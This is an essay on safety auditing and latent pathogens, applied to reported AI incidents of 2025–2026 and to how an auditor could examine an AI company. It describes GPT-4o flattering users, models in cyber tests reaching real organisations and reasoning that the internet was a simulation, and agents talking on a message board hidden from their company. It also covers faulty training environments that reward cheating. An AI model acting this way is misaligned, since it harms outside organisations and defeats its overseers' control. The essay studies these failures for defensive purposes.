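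Independence and competence can also conflict. Allford describes a survey of large multinational companies in which over half used only auditors from other sites in the same business. Such auditors know where trouble is likely, but they may sympathise too much with their colleagues and share their blind spots. An outsider has less reason to be lenient but may lack technical knowledge, such as the fact that cold makes steel brittle. Two thirds of the companies also covered major hazards within a general audit of safety, health and environment, and it is hard to find auditors who understand all of these well.

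Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Drew Rae examined audit reports and their corrective actions in *Audit masquerade*. Bateman, writing on the forum of the New Zealand magazine Safeguard, summarised Hutchinson's research as finding that audits were ineffective at detecting the weak signals that warn of disaster, and worked more as a source of comfort than as a way to identify serious problems. Audit reports are good evidence of what auditors pay attention to, but they can't show how much the auditors missed. Somebody else would have to examine the same sites to find that out.

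One reader replied that Bateman's argument misunderstands audits, which exist to provide assurance and not to identify hazards. That is reasonable if the company looks for hazards in some other way. But assurance is worth having only if the auditors would probably have noticed a serious problem, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how much its value depends on the chance that they would.

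Suppose a company has 300 sites, and 100 of them have a serious latent pathogen. Auditors find it at half of these and raise no false alarms. The other 250 sites get a clean report, but 50 of them (20%) have the pathogen. A clean report therefore reduces the chance that a site has the pathogen only from 33% to 20%. If the auditors found it 90% of the time, only 10 of 210 clean reports would be wrong, or about 5%. Few companies know which detection rate is closer to their own.

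### Preparing for the visit

Most sites know when the auditors are coming. Another person who replied to Bateman, and who supports construction crews during audits, wrote that a site will present itself at its best, so the auditors may not see the usual state of the work. In *Safety Audits Differently*, Hummerdal reports that practitioners say audits can lead people to create acceptable images of work instead of improving it. Allford cites a paper that advises companies on how to take control of an audit away from the auditors. These are mostly anecdotes, but they agree with each other, and sites have an obvious incentive to look good in an audit.

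Preparing for an audit can do lasting good, as when a hospital repairs its alarms the week before. It is a problem when the improvement is temporary, as when managers bring in extra nurses for the day. In the earlier example, staff were overloaded only 5% of the time, but nearly all the joint failures happened then. Auditors who attend five shifts chosen at random have a 77% chance of seeing no overload (0.95 to the power of 5). They would need to attend 45 random shifts for a 90% chance of seeing it, so it makes more sense to ask staff when the worst shifts are and go then.

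Allford found that some operators had begun to use unannounced or short-notice audits, including one company that gave 24 hours' notice. Short notice makes it harder for a site to change its behaviour for the auditors, but the people they need may be away. Either kind of audit can also easily miss start-ups and shutdowns, which are infrequent but dangerous.

### Softened findings

A finding can also be toned down before it reaches the people who could act on it. Allford cites the engineer Ian Sutton's warning that softening bad news for senior managers is a sign of a deteriorating safety culture.

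For Esso's inquiry into the Longford disaster, its parent company, Exxon, sent investigators from the United States. In their draft report, they considered the lack of a detailed HAZOP a contributing factor, but they didn't mention the missing study in their final report. According to the Victorian coroner, nobody gave evidence to explain the omission. The investigators may have had a good reason for it, but anyone who read only the final version would have missed what the Royal Commission came to see as a cause of the disaster.

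Official policy can also soften audit findings. In an opinion column for the Spectator, Burch repeats a Sunday Times report that NHS England suppressed damaging reports from the national clinical audits it funds. He writes that auditors are not allowed to make recommendations to the hospitals where they find problems. Those audits examine the quality of treatment rather than safety management, and the column is not neutral. Still, any auditor whose client controls publication could face the same pressure.

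### Findings that nobody acts on

At Texas City, many people had described the danger before the explosion in March 2005 killed 15 workers and injured 180. Gyenes lists more than 80 releases of flammable hydrocarbons in 2000 and 2001, which internal studies reported to management. Reviews between 2002 and 2004 found an inadequate understanding of major hazards. In 2003 and again in 2004, external auditors criticised how the refinery investigated incidents. Months before the explosion, an internal report warned that safety was not a priority and that people might die within 12 to 18 months.

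Another external auditor had pointed out that managers were not dealing robustly with the problems that inspections and audits revealed, but the company did not act on that finding.

An audit prevents harm only if someone finds the weakness, reports it accurately and repairs it properly. Suppose auditors find 60% of weaknesses, 80% of those are reported accurately, and the company properly repairs 50% of those reported. Then 24% of weaknesses are fixed. Finding 90% instead of 60% would raise that to 36%, while repairing 90% instead of 50% would raise it to 43%. These numbers are illustrative, but a company with a long list of unfinished actions should probably work through the list before paying for a more thorough audit.

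Counting finished actions can also mislead. If auditors raise 20 problems and the hospital quickly updates 18 forms, it can report 90% of the actions complete while the mixed pumps and the useless alarm limit remain. Gyenes recommends checking that each action meets the intent of the recommendation. For the pumps, this means watching a nurse set one, because somebody could mark the action complete after only sending a memo about units.

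### Evidence in favour of audits

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from accidents, which makes audits look worse than they are. When auditors find a corroded pipe and the company replaces it, nobody holds an inquiry. The accident cases are good evidence of how audits can fail, but not of how often they do.

Other research is more encouraging. Rangaraj Ramanujam (2003) used a financial firm's internal audits to count latent errors and study their relation to organisational change, so auditors can find at least some of these errors. They are easier to find in a financial firm than in a gas plant, though, because the firm's procedures and transactions leave records that auditors can compare directly. Counting errors also doesn't establish that correcting them prevented any losses.

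Researchers reviewed hospital audits to learn when they lead to better care. Change was more likely to last when staff had started the audit themselves, and a respected colleague's support was vital in persuading others that an audit was worth the effort. Staff could still come to support audits imposed from outside if they were able to share what they knew. The results also helped staff raise problems with their leaders, and an audit made it more acceptable to give colleagues feedback. That could have helped the Cincinnati team whose members kept quiet when a senior doctor gave the wrong sequence of shocks.

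These findings are about improving care in general, and staff often know what good treatment looks like before an audit begins. It is less clear that enthusiasm would help them notice a danger they have never heard of, such as the cold vessel at Longford, but it would make them more willing to tell an auditor about the nuisance alarms.

### Features of an audit that could find latent pathogens

The failures above suggest what a better audit would include. The table separates features supported by some evidence from those supported mainly by argument. Evidence from an accident shows that harm followed when a feature was missing, but nobody has run a trial of whether adding it prevents harm.

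| Feature | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Test defences in use, including at night | Evidence from Piper Alpha, Buncefield and the insecticide plant |
| Look for required studies that nobody has done | Evidence from Longford |
| Return to see whether each repair works | Evidence from Piper Alpha and Texas City |
| Involve the staff who do the work | Evidence from hospital audits |
| Audit again after a major change | Some evidence from Longford, otherwise argument |
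| Give short notice | Argument, though a few companies do it |
| Combine insiders with outside specialists | Argument |
| Send the auditors' own wording to the board | Argument |
| Measure how much the auditors miss | Argument |

Gyenes suggests an audit every five years, so that some of the people from the previous one are still there, and warns that too many audits make staff resentful. But at that interval, a latent pathogen that appears at a random time would exist for two and a half years on average before an auditor could find it. In the early 1990s, Esso moved its engineers from the Longford area to Melbourne, two hours away, and it later reduced the number of supervisors. It did not assess the risks of either change. A short audit after each change would have come when new weaknesses were most likely, and would have caused less resentment than a full audit every year.

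After Piper Alpha, Cullen recommended that operators regularly audit their own safety management and that the regulator review and audit that work, as ministers told Parliament (Hansard, 1990). The extra layer helps if the regulator visits the platform at night and tries a few of the tests itself. If it only reads the company's audit reports, it will miss whatever they omit and make them seem more reliable than they are.

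A company can estimate how much its auditors miss by sending two teams to the same site without letting them confer. Suppose the first team finds 20 weaknesses, the second finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. The first team found a third of what the second found. If it also found a third of everything there was to find, the site has about 60 weaknesses, and the two teams together have found only 30 of them. The true total is probably higher, because both teams will tend to notice the obvious weaknesses and miss the subtle ones, especially if they use the same checklist. A second audit roughly doubles the cost, so a company might do this at only a few sites, but it would then have some idea of how far to trust a clean report from the others.

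## Which ones have incidents at AI companies exposed?

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, have published several accounts of their own failures since 2025. These accounts describe missing tests, defences that nobody checked, and warnings that never reached the people in charge. The companies and their critics wrote all of them in hindsight, which makes a weakness look more obvious than it was, and one company has had to correct its first explanation.

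### A missing test for flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide whether to release the update measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some automated tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding, and others checked for dangerous answers. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small share of users to compare their reactions with those of other users, and expert testers spent time talking to the model.

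Some of the expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they couldn't quantify their unease. The test scores were good and the users in the trial seemed to like the update, so OpenAI released it. It later called this the wrong decision.

The missing test was a latent pathogen, and a change in training was the trigger. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it acknowledged can favour agreeable responses. The same preference probably made the trial results look good. The trial was a poor defence against flattery because it relied on the same user judgement that had helped to cause the problem. OpenAI also overruled the expert testers, who were a more independent check.

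The decision has something in common with the night before the Challenger launch, when engineers were worried but could not prove they were right. But as with the early memos about the shuttle's joint, it matters how often the same people had worried about things that turned out to be fine. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even without supporting numbers. The second promise is more valuable because it could also help with faults that nobody has written a test for.

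### Tests that reached real companies

Before releasing a model, AI companies measure how well it could carry out a cyberattack. They give it a fictional target on a closed network and switch off some of its safeguards. Irregular, a security company, builds and runs such tests for several of these companies. In 2026, some of its test environments had a live internet connection, although the models had been told there was none. Models from four companies reached the systems of real organisations.

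The table separates these cases from two others that became public that summer.

| Company whose model was involved | Who ran the tests | Was internet access intended? | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Irregular | No | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Irregular | No | 4 August |
| Meta | Irregular | No | 6 August |
| Google | Irregular | No | 18 September |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute | Yes | 4 August |
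| OpenAI (Hugging Face breach) | OpenAI | No | 21 July |

Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its model, Claude, had entered outside systems, which belonged to three organisations in all. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. The first known harm therefore came about six months before anyone noticed.

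The open connection is a good example of a latent pathogen, because the great majority of runs stayed inside the test environment. The trigger varied. In the case Anthropic considered most serious, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Irregular normally checks invented names for such overlaps, but its *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the first review missed this one. It adds that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made them hard to spot.

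The latent pathogen, an open internet connection, would have been much easier to find than the incidents. The incidents occurred at a rate of six in 141,006, so someone who read 1,000 random transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. Trying to load a web page from one of the affected machines would have revealed the connection within a minute. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and acknowledged that either company could have checked. This is much like the ward where the nurses rely on the alarms and the engineers rely on the nurses.

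The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately connected its tests to the internet. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the tests began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI (2026). The institute knew the connection was open, so it had a reason to watch the traffic.

It is still unclear whether anybody at Anthropic or Irregular saw a warning. The US congressman Casar (2026) asked Anthropic in a letter whether staff at either company had noticed unexpected network traffic before 23 July, and who was responsible for reviewing the logs. He wrote that Anthropic had not answered when he first asked. If somebody had noticed the traffic and dismissed it, the diagnosis would change, because the weakness would have been known.

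### Did different people fall into the same trap?

Similar incidents at four companies suggest an error trap, but one mistake that affected four customers could also explain them. Irregular favours the second explanation, writing that the public disclosures all concern the same underlying issue, which came from a single test scenario. A spokesperson called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

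Irregular's explanation doesn't fully match Anthropic's, which describes three incidents in three different scenarios, only one of which involved the overlapping name. "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident," the computer scientist Alan Woodward said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Woodward also noticed that Irregular had offered three explanations for the overlap: an oversight, a website too obscure to find, and the possibility that someone registers a name after the test is written. One of Irregular's proposed remedies is to recheck names before every run, which would directly address only the third explanation.

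Irregular has not said how the connection came to be open in several scenarios, so it is unclear whether its staff fell into an error trap. If different engineers each left it open, something about the work was probably misleading them. One possible cause is time pressure, since Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. If the engineers all copied the same template, there was only one error.

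The instructions given to the models are a better candidate. Anthropic's instructions said there was no internet access but didn't state which systems were part of the exercise. Staff at the UK institute named some systems as off limits but didn't explain how the models could use the internet, and the institute considers this omission a possible contributing cause. Two groups working on different tests left a similar gap. This is an easy mistake to make because the person who writes an exercise already knows its limits.

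One can also treat the models as the workers and ask whether a different model would have done the same thing. Several did, which suggests an error trap. But the model mattered as well as the circumstances. When Anthropic recreated a faulty exercise in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

Anthropic's first account, written six days after it found the incidents, had put more weight on the circumstances. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). It based this partly on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning was biased and that the models had acted recklessly.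 It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model had written.

### One supplier, four companies

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that a single faulty test environment is a matter of supplier management rather than of AI models' abilities. Anthropic's later findings show that this is too simple, but the shared supplier still matters. The latent pathogens were the open connection and the lack of a check that would have found it. Sharing a supplier was not itself a pathogen, but it spread the open connection to several companies at once.

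Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of leaving a connection open in a given year. The table compares four companies that use separate suppliers to four companies that share one.

| | Four suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| At least one company affected | 19% | 5% |
| All four affected | 6 in a million | 5% |
| Average number of companies affected | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In this example, sharing a supplier makes problems less frequent, but each one affects every company. It also removes the chance to spot a bad arrangement by comparing companies. Piper Alpha's practice with its fire pumps stood out from that of other platforms, but someone comparing the four AI companies might have found the same arrangement at each and thought it normal.

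A shared supplier can also pass on a warning quickly. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. Four separate suppliers would have had less reason to check their own tests.

The public had to wait longer, until Google confirmed its case seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement. According to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*, Google had not considered public disclosure necessary because the model's safety mechanisms had eventually stopped it. But Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that the model had already accessed protected systems at three companies. Even if the safety mechanisms had stopped the model before it gained access, the event would have been a near miss, and other organisations can't learn from near misses, which Reason calls "free lessons", if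 they never hear about them.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. This removes the immediate danger but doesn't ensure that the AI companies will check the next supplier's environment themselves.

### What Anthropic changed

In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused its cyber tests and then added several others:

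- Staff and outside testers must verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed.
- They must confirm that the task can be solved, because a model that cannot reach its target is more likely to look elsewhere.
- Instructions must state which systems and actions are allowed. They should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that it has no access.
- An automated monitor watches each run, stops it if the model goes out of bounds, and alerts a person.

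The first rule is a direct search for the latent pathogen, while the second and third should remove error traps. The monitor is a defence in case the others fail. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices. The list is sensible, but a commitment is evidence only that a rule exists, as the audits at Buncefield and the insecticide plant showed.

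Anthropic had begun a large effort to improve security before the incidents. From April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new features. It wrote that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The work had strengthened the systems that held valuable secrets. A test full of invented companies seemed to contain nothing worth protecting, and few would have thought harm could start there.

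The post also describes an earlier weakness, in training. Models learn partly by practising tasks in training environments, and a faulty environment can reward cheating. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Its automated checks had sometimes identified a fault correctly, but human reviewers had dismissed the warning as a false alarm. Operators at Longford had also become used to alarms, and in both cases the volume of warnings may have made real ones easier to miss.

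Anthropic suspects that such faults contributed to the summer's incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 faulty environments. In simulations, that model behaved much worse than Anthropic's released models. The experiment is good evidence that faulty environments can cause this kind of behaviour, but not that they caused these incidents. Anthropic's later investigation found no single root cause for the biased reasoning.

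Another gap at Anthropic lasted longer. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in a risk report in August. A missing filter is a latent pathogen that is particularly hard to notice, because ordinary chats work just as well without it.

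### California's complaint against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. The state alleges that about 700 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) took part in the breach over roughly two and a half days. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on the case.

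OpenAI allegedly ignored obvious signs, in the weeks before the breach, that its agents had left their test environment. Some evidence supports a missed warning. According to Casar's letter, OpenAI's own report acknowledged that an internal team had seen unauthorised communication between models in late May, but that nobody escalated its significance. Earlier in August, OpenAI researchers had told Fortune (2026) that the models used an internal message board without the company's knowledge.

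Both accounts could be true, because one team can know something that the people making decisions do not, as with the waivers for Challenger's booster joint. If the late May observation never reached anyone with the authority to stop the tests, the lack of a route for bad news was a latent pathogen. The observation predates the breach, but hindsight may have made it stand out from other oddities the team saw that spring.

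The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all of these incidents. IBTimes UK points out that the figure came from the company and doesn't mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

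The 80 episodes are hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how serious each episode was. Knowing what OpenAI changed after each one would be more useful. The 80 could be a sign of careful monitoring if OpenAI investigated every episode and tightened its controls, but they would look more like the six waivers before Challenger's last flight if the testing went on much as before.

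Pilots confide in NASA because it can't punish them. OpenAI's figure now appears in a lawsuit that seeks penalties, so other companies may decide it is safer not to collect such figures. This doesn't mean the state should ignore serious failures, but a lawsuit is a poor way to encourage candid reporting.

Bonta's broadest claim is that the breach was the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and continued testing despite evidence that its protections were inadequate. If internal records confirm this, they would be good evidence of how OpenAI made those decisions, but weaker evidence of its culture as a whole. The GPT-4o release could serve as a second example, but both decisions attract attention because they went badly, and OpenAI must also have delayed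 or changed releases that nobody remembers. A staff survey from before the breach, like Boeing's in 2016, would be better evidence of the culture.

OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem (quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). It has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

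That last point weakens the claim that OpenAI's own culture was the main cause, though the cases at other companies mostly involved a supplier's open connection. It does little to defend OpenAI on safety, since a weakness shared by a whole industry can still cause harm. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), whereas Bonta's office called it "entirely foreseeable". They disagree about when the warning came, which only records from before July can settle.

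### The argument from past disasters

In their paper on the normalisation of deviance, Barkett and colleagues look for a pattern behind such incidents. They compare AI companies with the organisations responsible for Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, and match each of the paper's four mechanisms to AI development.

| Mechanism | Main historical example | Proposed equivalent in AI |
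|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | NASA's launch schedule | Competition between companies, and between the US and China |
| False assurance from past success | Shuttle flights that survived O-ring damage | Good test scores and releases without a catastrophe |
| Structural secrecy | Problems at Three Mile Island that staff handled informally | Safety staff whose concerns may not reach those who approve releases |
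| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA | Companies that write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

The match on oversight is the most convincing, because anyone can check who writes and enforces the policies. The evidence about pressure is weaker. Barkett and colleagues claim that people who urge caution now have to prove their case, but three of the four works they cite for this date from 2014 to 2018. Those works can explain why competition might have this effect, but they can't show what happened inside AI companies years later.

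The choice of cases is a bigger problem. All three ended in disaster, so like Rasmussen's court reports they leave out organisations that avoided one, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in every industry it covered, from healthcare to rail. This makes it more likely that AI companies have them too, but it makes them a weaker sign of disaster. If, for example, 90% of organisations heading for a disaster had all four mechanisms, and 60% of other organisations did too, finding them at an AI company would multiply the odds of disaster by only 1.5.

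Some of the incidents of 2025 and 2026 fit the theory better than others. If nobody knew about the open connection at Irregular, nobody could have come to accept it, so Turner's idea of an incubation period fits that case better. OpenAI did not relax a standard for sycophancy when it released GPT-4o, because it had no test for it. The theory is a closer fit for the reviewers at Anthropic who dismissed valid warnings. It may fit OpenAI's 80 episodes even better, depending on what the company did after each one.

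Barkett and colleagues write that their evidence is consistent with normalisation but that "consistency is not proof". Staff departures and revised safety policies could also mean that companies are learning. To tell the difference, they suggest comparing the dates and direction of policy changes with other events. Companies are probably learning if they mostly tighten their rules after new safety findings, while normalisation is more likely if they mostly loosen them after a competitor's release. Researchers could do this with policies that companies have already published, without waiting for an accident to choose their cases.

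## How could an auditor look for them in an AI company?

Published policies and incident reports show only part of what happens inside a company. An auditor who could interview staff, watch them work and read internal records would have a better chance of finding latent pathogens before they did harm. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits with this kind of access. Independent auditors would verify a frontier AI company's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards.

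Brundage and colleagues write that auditors should check not only whether safety policies exist but also whether the company's culture "actively seeks out" latent pathogens and error traps before these cause incidents. This advice appears in a footnote about the ladder of safety cultures, which runs from pathological to generative, in an appendix on safety-critical engineering. The footnote gives no method, and its only reference is a consultancy's web page about the ladder. In another appendix, they say they know of no established precedents for assessing the risk culture or internal processes of AI companies.

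An auditor who took the footnote seriously would therefore have to borrow a method from elsewhere. The rest of the proposal is still useful because it covers what to examine, how deeply and how often.

### The company as the unit of audit

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can give a false impression of the rest. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen:

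- Auditors examine the main product and miss a riskier internal model that has more permissions.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit, so the findings describe a system that no longer exists.
- Each part is safe alone but the combination is not. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat, yet help with it when another program splits the task into harmless-looking steps.
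- The company protects its public service well but leaves its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, easier to steal.

The test environments of 2026 fit the first description. Auditors examining Claude as customers used it would have had no reason to check a supplier's test machines, where the open internet connection was.

To avoid these errors, auditors would look at a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. Governance includes who makes decisions, how staff respond to incidents, and the safety culture.

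### Four levels of assurance

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) is a measure of how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions. It is not a grade for the company, since auditors could conclude with high confidence that the company's safeguards are poor. The costs and dates below are rough estimates that Brundage and colleagues made in January 2026.

| Level | Duration | How auditors examine the organisation | Cost | When feasible |
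|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Read the documents provided and interview key staff about reporting lines | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Read escalation logs and decision records, and ask staff how decisions are really made | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Review major decisions as they happen and assess safety culture | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
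| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Send several independent teams and make unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At AAL-1, auditors largely rely on what the company tells them and can't detect gaps between its documents and what people do, which rules out most of a search for latent pathogens. AAL-2 looks like the lowest level at which the search makes sense, because auditors can interview people across the company and see information about past incidents. The proposal lists an assessment of safety culture only at AAL-3, but an auditor could start on it sooner.

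A higher assurance level may also help less than it seems to. Much of what AAL-3 and AAL-4 add protects against deception, such as records that nobody can secretly alter, but people don't hide weaknesses they haven't noticed. A tamper-proof log of an open internet connection is useful only if somebody thinks to look for the connection. For finding unnoticed weaknesses, the more valuable additions are the authority to examine anything and several years to do it.

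### Access and timing

Brundage and colleagues sort the information that a company could give auditors into six groups. The right-hand column lists ways each group might help auditors find latent pathogens.

| Group | Examples | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| System access | Querying a model with and without its safeguards | Test whether a filter works |
| System information | System logs, test results, records of computing use | Compare what happened with what staff believe happened |
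| Governance and process | Decision logs, escalation threads, staff interviews, casual conversations | Follow a warning to see who received it |
| Operational and contextual | Attendance at meetings, walkthroughs of a task | See work as done |
| External feedback | User complaints, letters from outside researchers | Find warnings that insiders dismissed |
| Public information | Published safety reports, regulatory filings | Compare public claims with practice |

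A walkthrough, in which the auditor follows a task from start to finish, is probably the most valuable item in the table for finding error traps. Casual conversations belong in the table too, because an engineer may mention an awkward workaround over lunch that would never come up in a formal interview.

The proposal sets the timing of each check by how fast its subject changes. Auditors would review governance, safety culture and incident response in depth once or twice a year. A training run, a release or an incident would trigger an extra review. Automated monitoring would cover whatever can change from day to day, such as a system's configuration. Auditors would state the assumptions behind every finding, and the finding would lapse when one of them stopped being true. This is close to Leveson's idea of monitoring the assumptions on which safety depends.

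Governance sometimes changes quickly, though. Within a week, a reorganisation can alter who hears bad news. Esso never assessed the risk of moving its engineers away from Longford. It would be sensible for reorganisations and new suppliers to also trigger a review.

### A procedure borrowed from other industries

The procedure below combines methods from aviation, oil, nuclear power and medicine. Each method has been used in at least one of those industries, but the combination is untested in an AI company.

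1. Choose a process in which a mistake could do serious harm.
2. Trace the work as done.
3. Score its steps for error traps.
4. Interview staff and rate the failure types.
5. Follow a sample of near misses until the repair.
6. Find out who can stop a launch and whether anyone has.
7. Report conditions, not culprits.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) support this emphasis on process in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, arguing that auditors can't judge an AI system from the finished product alone. For example, if somebody tampers with the training data, the effect may not be noticeable in the final model.

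### Setting up a test environment

Suppose an AI company tests how well its models can hack. For each test, an engineer builds a closed environment with fictional targets. This is a good process for an auditor to examine because many engineers do the work, often in a hurry, and a mistake could let a model reach real organisations.

The auditor reads the written procedure, then sits with several engineers, one at a time, while each builds an environment. Under the procedure, the engineers are supposed to install software from an internal store, but the store often lacks something, so they open an internet connection for a few minutes and download it. The procedure doesn't cover opening the connection, so it has no step for closing it.

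The auditor can now score the real steps as in the photocopier example, except that the first point goes to any step the engineer reaches when the environment already works.

| Step | Written down? | Already works | Out of sight | Not required later | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy an earlier environment | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check that new target names aren't real websites | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
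| Open a connection to get missing software | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Install the software and try the task | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Close the connection | No | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Switch on the traffic monitor | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Closing the connection gets the same score as taking the last page off the photocopier, for the same reasons. An auditor who had scored only the written procedure would have missed it. The score is a prediction, so the auditor next needs to check whether different engineers have left the connection open.

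The best repair is to provide the missing software, so that nobody needs the connection. The company could also write a program that tries to load an outside web page before each test and blocks the test if the page loads, so that someone has to close the connection before the test can start. To check the program, the auditor can leave a connection open on purpose, with no model in the environment, and try to start a test.

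This scoring would miss a vague instruction to the model. To find one, the auditor could give the instructions to a colleague who has never seen the exercise and ask which systems the model may touch. If the colleague can't tell, the instructions need rewriting.

### How many set-ups to examine

If 5% of set-ups have a fault, a randomly chosen one has a 95% chance of not having it. The chance that none of *n* set-ups has the fault is 0.95 to the power of *n*, which first drops below 5% when *n* is 59. The auditor therefore has to examine 59 set-ups to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. The last column assumes that each set-up takes 20 minutes to examine.

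| Share of set-ups with the fault | Set-ups to examine | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | About 20 hours |
| 1% | 299 | About 100 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 1,000 hours |

Dividing 3 by the fault's rate gives the approximate sample size. Finding rare faults by hand soon takes too much work, so it makes sense to automate any check a computer can do. For example, a program can test every environment for an open connection. Sampling is better suited to checks that need a person, such as judging whether instructions are clear.

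Fifty-nine clean environments don't prove that the rest are clean. If the company builds 2,000 a year and 60 of them (3%) are faulty, there is still a 17% chance that the auditor would examine 59 and find no faults.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor chooses at random, recognises the fault every time, and that the set-ups are independent. If the auditor spots the fault only 80% of the time, the number of set-ups to check for a fault present in 5% of them rises from 59 to 74. Copying is a bigger problem. If engineers made all 59 environments from three templates, the auditor has mostly learned about those three templates. It would be better to list the templates first and examine every one.

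### Asking staff what happened

The open connection may be one result of a wider weakness, so the auditor also interviews staff about the eleven failure types from Tripod Delta. As in the original questionnaire, the questions are about recent events. These four questions are invented examples.

| Failure type | In the past four weeks, have you... | Record to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | done a necessary step that the procedure leaves out? | Notes from the walkthroughs |
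| Incompatible goals | started a test before finishing the checks? | Times of checks and tests |
| Communication | learned of a supplier's change only after it affected you? | Messages from the supplier |
| Defences | dismissed a warning without opening the log? | The monitor's records |

The right-hand column is there because people's answers alone are not enough. Hudson and Hudson (2021), in *Safety Culture Stories*, call the usual approach of distributing and analysing surveys "essentially ad hoc and self-fulfilling". They argue that understanding a safety culture requires knowing both what an organisation says and what it does. Aviation also uses varied methods. The FAA's *Safety Culture Assessment Continuous Improvement in Aviation* covers interviews and focus groups, reporting programmes, observations, reviews of incidents and accidents, and combinations of these.

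With no benchmark from similar companies, the auditor would have to compare teams with each other. But in a team of six, one unusual answer could identify the person who gave it, so the auditor should keep the interview notes and give the company only combined results.

### Following near misses to the repair

The auditor next picks about ten near misses. Some should come from the company's official register and others from places where people first notice trouble, such as the monitor's alerts or staff chat. Checking the second group against the register shows how much goes unrecorded. For each near miss, the auditor asks who noticed it, whom they told, what changed, and whether the change still works.

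Suppose the monitor flagged outside traffic in March. The engineer closed the connection, repeated the test and marked the ticket "fixed". Two other engineers did the same in May and July. The register shows three closed tickets, but the software is still missing from the store, so the error trap remains.

An empty register would be worse. Manheim and colleagues write that auditors should expect a responsible company to have records of safety failures it caught itself, and should treat their absence as a warning sign. A small company that runs few tests might legitimately have few records. The monitor can help an auditor judge whether this is the case, since 40 alerts and an empty register would be hard to explain.

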